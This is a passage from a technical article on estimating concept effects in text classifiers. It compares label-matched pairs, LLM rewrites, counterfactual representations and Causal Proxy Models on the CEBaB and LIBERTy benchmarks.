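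Toker and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns which features matter for the task, so its nearest neighbours are more relevant. This could work if the embedding records the separate concepts and ignores style. It would also help explain why the method did best on DeBERTa (an average error of 0.16, against 0.48 for GPT-4o), since in that case the encoder is practically a copy of the model being explained. But scores this good could also arise if the search had started from the counterfactual text, although the paper says it started from the original. It would help to check whether the model's outputs for the matches are closer to its outputs for the original texts or for the counterfactuals. Until someone does, it seems unwise to adopt the method based on its LIBERTy results alone, especially as it failed on CEBaB.

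### Ranking concepts by their average effects

LIBERTy also includes a test of average effects, which the original CEBaB experiments lacked. For each concept, Toker and colleagues added up the absolute average effects on all output classes, then averaged these totals over the concept's possible changes. They then checked how many pairs of concepts each method put in the right order, where guessing would get half right.

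| Method | Violence | Disease | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on the outcome | 86% | 88% | 78% |
| ConVecs | 83% | 88% | 75% |
| Label matching | 78% | 84% | 69% |
| Generated by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 48% | 60% |

Label matching is considerably better than guessing, and on the interviews it is about as accurate as generation. Its accuracy varies between models. For DeBERTa, it ordered all 21 pairs of symptoms correctly but only 18 of the 28 pairs of concepts in the CVs. Human annotators also had the most trouble finding concepts in the CVs, where they could identify or infer only 85% of the intended values, compared with 98% for the interviews and 100% for the medical posts. If people can't find a concept in the text, a classifier will probably struggle to label it. The ordering scores don't measure the sizes of the effects, which could still be wrong.

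### Changing the representation instead of the text

A fourth approach needs neither a match nor a rewrite. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* describes how to alter the embedding that a classifier uses to make its prediction:

1. Find the directions in the embedding that are correlated with the concept. A concept with three values has at most two such directions.
2. Split the query's embedding into the part along these directions, $x^{\parallel}$, and the rest, $x^{\perp}$.
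3. Using only texts with the new concept value, fit a linear regression that predicts $x^{\parallel}$ from $x^{\perp}$.
4. Keep the query's $x^{\perp}$, replace its $x^{\parallel}$ with the regression's prediction, and run the classifier on the result.

Suppose each part is a single number, and the lobster review has $x^{\parallel}=1.3$ and $x^{\perp}=0.4$. If the regression for reviews with bad food is $x^{\parallel}=-1+0.5x^{\perp}$, the altered embedding has $x^{\parallel}=-0.8$ and keeps $x^{\perp}=0.4$.

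The method takes little compute, and it works for concepts that would be hard to change in a text. It resembles an average over many matches, because the regression uses all the texts with the new value and most of its information about the query comes through $x^{\perp}$. But it needs access to the classifier's internals, so it can't explain a model that returns only its outputs.

It is also vulnerable to confounding. The paper's causal graph for a text and its classifier contains one concept and no confounders. If bad food and rude service tend to occur together, the directions correlated with food will also contain information about service. Replacing $x^{\parallel}$ may then also change the information about service in the lobster review. The regression can restore the correct information only if it can be predicted from the rest of the embedding.

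The first two steps are closely related to LEACE, a method that erases a concept from an embedding without adding a new value. Toker and colleagues tested LEACE on the medical posts, and it had an error of 0.65 and an order-faithfulness of 0.46. Erasure alone is therefore a poor substitute for a counterfactual. We can infer little from this about the regression step, which supplies the new value.

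### What can go wrong with a rewrite or a match

A rewrite can change things it should have kept. Suppose a language model rewrites reviews to make the food bad, and in one review out of ten it also turns good service into bad service. Because the service effect is 1.42 stars, this adds about 0.14 stars to the estimate of BERT's food effect. Averaging more rewrites won't remove this bias, because the same model will tend to make the same mistake again. Running concept classifiers on each rewrite can catch many such errors, and Gat and colleagues filtered their training texts this way.

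Rewrites are also inconsistent when the target concept influences another. For the cough example, the researchers asked GPT-4 to make the patient's cough milder and told it that the cough could affect the sore throat. One rewrite left the sore throat nearly as bad as before, while the other made it much milder. Either could be a reasonable counterfactual, but nothing ensures that GPT-4 produces the two outcomes in realistic proportions.

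A third risk is that a rewrite may not read like anything a real writer would produce. If it combines praise for the room with an abrupt insult about the food, the explained model may respond to the odd style as well as to the food. A matched review avoids this problem because it is real, and it reflects how people in that population write about bad food. The error from a matched review on a single query is usually much larger than the error from a careful rewrite, but more of it is random and averages out over many queries.

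## Can label-matched pairs be used to train an explanation method?

Matched reviews can also be used to train an explanation method instead of serving as direct estimates. Wu and colleagues trained a network, which they call a Causal Proxy Model (CPM), on tens of thousands of matched pairs to predict how the explained model's output changes when a concept changes. Its error was well below that of an estimate from a single matched review, and lower still when they trained it on human-edited pairs.

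### How a Causal Proxy Model works

A CPM, written $P$, starts with the same architecture and weights as the explained model $N$. It then learns to reproduce $N$'s output when given an ordinary text. When given a text and an indication of a concept change, it learns to predict $N$'s output for the other text in the pair, without seeing that text.

The token variant indicates the change by adding a new token (a unit of input, like a word) to the end of the query. Each concept value has its own token, so CEBaB needs 12. For a pair $(x,\tilde x)$ the two losses are

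$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mimic}}=\mathrm{CE}_S\bigl(N(x),\,P(x)\bigr),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IN}}=\mathrm{CE}_S\bigl(N(\tilde x),\,P(x;t_{C\leftarrow c'})\bigr)$$

where $t_{C\leftarrow c'}$ is the token and $\mathrm{CE}_S$ is a smoothed cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two outputs agree. The second loss has three times the weight of the first. If the pair consists of the lobster review and review A from the invented pool, $P$ reads the lobster review followed by the token for bad food, and training moves its output towards 0.10, which is $N$'s output for A. To explain a new review, the researcher adds the token and computes $P(x;t_{C\leftarrow c'})-N(x)$.

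The hidden-state variant has no extra tokens. It reserves part of the network's internal representation for each concept. In BERT, this is a slice of 192 numbers in the tenth of twelve layers. Training works as follows:

1. Pick a source text $s$, which can be any training text with the new concept value.
2. Run $P$ on $s$ and record the numbers in the concept's slice, $H_s^C$.
3. Run $P$ on the query, but replace its own slice with the recorded one.
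4. Adjust $P$ so that its output moves towards $N(\tilde x)$.

The corresponding loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HI}}=\mathrm{CE}_S\bigl(N(\tilde x),\,P_{H^C\leftarrow H_s^C}(x)\bigr)$$

Another loss trains a small network to predict the concept's label from its slice. The source text may differ from the query in every other concept, so the method works only if the slice contains information about the target concept and little else. For BERT trained on matched pairs, picking the source text without regard to its labels raised the L2 error from 0.60 to 0.74.

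Once trained, the token variant needs no concept labels, while the hidden-state variant still needs a source text with the right label. Both start from $N$'s weights, so they need access to the explained model's internals, which direct matching does not.

### The two sets of training pairs

To build the matched set, Wu and colleagues took the 1,755 training texts without the additional edits and paired each with others that differ from it in exactly one concept label. This gave 74,574 pairs, about 42 per text. Each text could change in eight ways (two other values for each of four concepts), so it had roughly five matches per change. They also paired texts with themselves so that the network would learn to predict no change when there is none.

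The human-edited set has 19,684 edit pairs, drawn from all 11,728 training texts. In both sets, each pair serves in both directions.

Matched pairs can be very loose. In one published example, the intended change is to make the service positive. The first text is "food was decent but not great" and its match begins "Lovely evening - good service and wonderful food." The service changed as intended, but so did the opinion of the food and the reviewer's mood.

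### Scores by type of pair

These are the L2 errors on CEBaB's human-edited test pairs for the five-class task. The best earlier result is the lowest error that any method in the original benchmark achieved for that model.

| Explained model | Best earlier result | One match, used directly | Token, matched pairs | Hidden-state, matched pairs | Token, human edits | Hidden-state, human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
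| BERT | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Matched pairs are clearly useful for training. The token variant trained on them improves on the best earlier result for all four models, though the improvement is only a quarter to two fifths as large as when the same variant is trained on human edits. It also passes two tests that single matches failed. Its L2 for BERT is well below the roughly 0.8 that an estimate of no change would score, and its cosine distances (0.46 to 0.50) are lower than those of a random review (0.53 to 0.57).

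Wu and colleagues say that both variants beat the earlier methods "in every evaluation setting by a large margin." This is slightly too strong for matched pairs, because the hidden-state variant's norm difference for RoBERTa, 0.45, only ties the best earlier result.

Even in the matched condition, the scores also depend on some human edits. The researchers stopped training when the cosine distance on a separate set of human-edited pairs stopped improving, and they seem to have chosen the hidden-state variant's layer and slice width by its test scores. Someone without edited texts would have to make these choices another way and might get slightly worse scores.

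### Why training tolerates noisy matches

During training, the network is given many matches for similar queries, some harsh and some mild. It can't predict which one will come next, so its best prediction is their average.

Suppose $N$'s output for the true counterfactual is 0.20, and the query has four matches with outputs of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.35. Each match used alone would be off by 0.10 or 0.15. A network trained with all four outputs as targets has to make one prediction for them. Its average squared error is 0.026 if it predicts 0.10 or 0.30, but 0.016 if it predicts their mean, 0.20, which is also the output for the true counterfactual.

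Now suppose that all four matches also contain an unlabelled complaint about the bill, which lowers each output by 0.05.

| | Outputs of the matches | Best prediction | Training loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No systematic difference | 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Complaints about the bill | 0.00, 0.05, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.016 | −0.05 |

The random variation again disappears, but the network now predicts 0.15, and more matches of the same kind would not change that. The training loss is the same in both rows, so it does not reveal the bias.

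Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, proved a general version of this result. They trained networks to predict costly explanation scores, such as how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, from cheap and noisy estimates of those scores. With a squared-error loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert P-\tilde a\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert P-\mathbb{E}[\tilde a\mid x]\rVert^2+\text{noise}$$

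where $\tilde a$ is the noisy target for the input $x$. The noise term doesn't depend on $P$, so it doesn't change which prediction is best. If the targets are unbiased, the network can learn the right function. If they are biased, the squared bias remains as an error that no amount of training removes. For a linear model, Covert and colleagues also showed that noisier targets weaken the guarantee on how quickly training converges.

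Two details differ in a CPM. First, it uses cross-entropy instead of squared error. The best prediction under cross-entropy is also the average target, but Wu and colleagues first smooth the outputs with a temperature of 2, which makes confident predictions less extreme. This adds a small systematic error. With two classes and matches at 0.02 and 0.50, the usual form of this smoothing leads the network to predict 0.17 instead of the true average, 0.26.

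Second, the 74,574 pairs contain at most 1,755 different target texts. As with reused matches, a few harsh reviews in a small cell appear in many pairs, and training doesn't remove that noise.

### Is a trained CPM more than an average of matches?

Matches are random apart from their labels, so nothing else about the query helps to predict a match's output. An ideal network trained on matched pairs would therefore predict the mean output of all matches in the target cell. This is consistent with the token variant's L2, which is 20% to 24% below that of a single match. Under ideal conditions, averaging unlimited matches would lower the root-mean-square error by 29%.

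Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to the explicit counterfactual training signal, since S-Learner barely improved when they added the paired texts to its data. This evidence is weak in the case of matched pairs, because the matches come from the same ordinary training texts and adding them gives S-Learner little or nothing new. S-Learner also subtracts a prediction of the query's output, while a CPM subtracts the actual output. A better control would average ten or more matches directly, or subtract the actual output from S-Learner's prediction. *MCCE* tests the second control, but only against a CPM trained on human edits.

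Even if a trained CPM is no more accurate than an average, it may be more convenient. It can give an estimate when the required cell is empty, because it learns from similar combinations of labels. The token variant also needs only one run of the network for each change.

### What explains the remaining gap?

Human edits lowered the token variant's L2 for BERT from 0.63 to 0.45. A bias in the matched pairs would produce such a gap, and could do so without changing the average effect. If a model gives lower outputs to long reviews, for example, a network trained on matches will predict outputs that are too low for short queries and too high for long ones, as direct matching does on average. An edited short review usually stays short, so a network trained on edits can learn to take length into account. In the analysis of Covert and colleagues, the bias counts separately for each input, so errors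 in opposite directions don't cancel.

The gap doesn't prove that this is what happened, because the two sets of pairs differ in several other ways:

- The matched set has almost four times as many pairs but less than a sixth as many different texts.
- The human-edited set includes the work of CEBaB's editors, and so does the test set. A network trained on it can learn how editors tend to phrase a change, which may help on the test without making the estimates truer.
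- Only the matched set includes texts paired with themselves.

The editors' style probably isn't the main reason. If we treat the L2 scores as root-mean-square errors, the gap in squared error is $0.63^2-0.45^2=0.19$. When the researchers used matches directly, adding edited texts to the pool lowered BERT's squared error by only about 0.03. But that test measures only whether edits make better random matches, not how much a network gains from training on an editor's changes to a particular review. A more direct test would be to build matched pairs from all 11,728 texts and train on 19,684 of those pairs, since the source and number of the texts would then be the same.

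### Prompting GPT-3 with the same pairs

Wu and colleagues also gave the pairs to GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, as examples in a prompt. GPT-3 then wrote a counterfactual for the query, and the researchers ran the model being explained on it. Each prompt contained either six human-edited pairs or four matched pairs.

| Explained model | L2: human-edited examples | L2: matched examples | Norm diff.: matched examples | Norm diff.: token CPM, matched pairs |
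|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| RoBERTa | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| LSTM | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

With human-edited examples, GPT-3 is about as accurate as a CPM. With matched examples, it does much worse, and its L2 for GPT-2 and the LSTM is worse than the best earlier result. GPT-3 seems to have learned from the matched examples to write a new review instead of editing the old one. One query described a couple who were excited to visit a famous chef's restaurant but disappointed with the food. GPT-3 replaced it with "The service was amazing and the food was alright."

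The averaging argument helps explain why a CPM works better with matched pairs. GPT-3 produces one text per query, with some randomness in its wording, so its output resembles another single match. However, GPT-3 has a lower norm difference than the token CPM for BERT and RoBERTa, which is expected if averaging makes a CPM's estimated effects smaller.

### Replacing the explained model with its proxy

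A CPM also learns to reproduce $N$'s ordinary outputs, so it could replace $N$ and explain its own predictions. For BERT, the token variant trained on matched pairs has the same macro-F1 on the star ratings as the original (0.70), and the hidden-state variant has 0.67.

Wu and colleagues report that both variants explain their own behavior better than they explain $N$'s. With matched pairs, this holds only for the hidden-state variant, and not on every measure. Its L2 falls from 0.60 to 0.52 for BERT and from 0.64 to 0.41 for the LSTM, while the token variant's scores stay the same for all four models. L2 may also have fallen partly because the new model's concept effects are smaller and so easier to estimate. And a more explainable replacement doesn't help a researcher auditing a model already in use, because she needs to explain that model.

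### Later work on matched training pairs

Later tests on text have mostly not used matches for training. *MCCE* in 2024 and Toker and colleagues in 2026 both used them only as direct estimates.

The closest recent parallel is *CounterFlow* (2026), which trains a network to turn an image of one class into an image of another. It uses pairs of real images, one from each class, matched so that the two are close together in the internal representation of a pretrained network. Training uses points interpolated between the two images. The trained network needs no further matching, only a new image and a target class. Unlike a CPM, which estimates the effect of a named concept, *CounterFlow* aims to produce an altered image that belongs to another class.

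But its choice of pairs suggests an improvement for reviews. A researcher could train a CPM on the nearest matches in the learned space of Gat and colleagues instead of on random ones. If the matches resemble their queries in length, cuisine or tone, those features help to predict the match's output, so training encourages the network to preserve them. The gain might be modest, since using the nearest matches directly lowered the average error only from 0.58 to 0.52.
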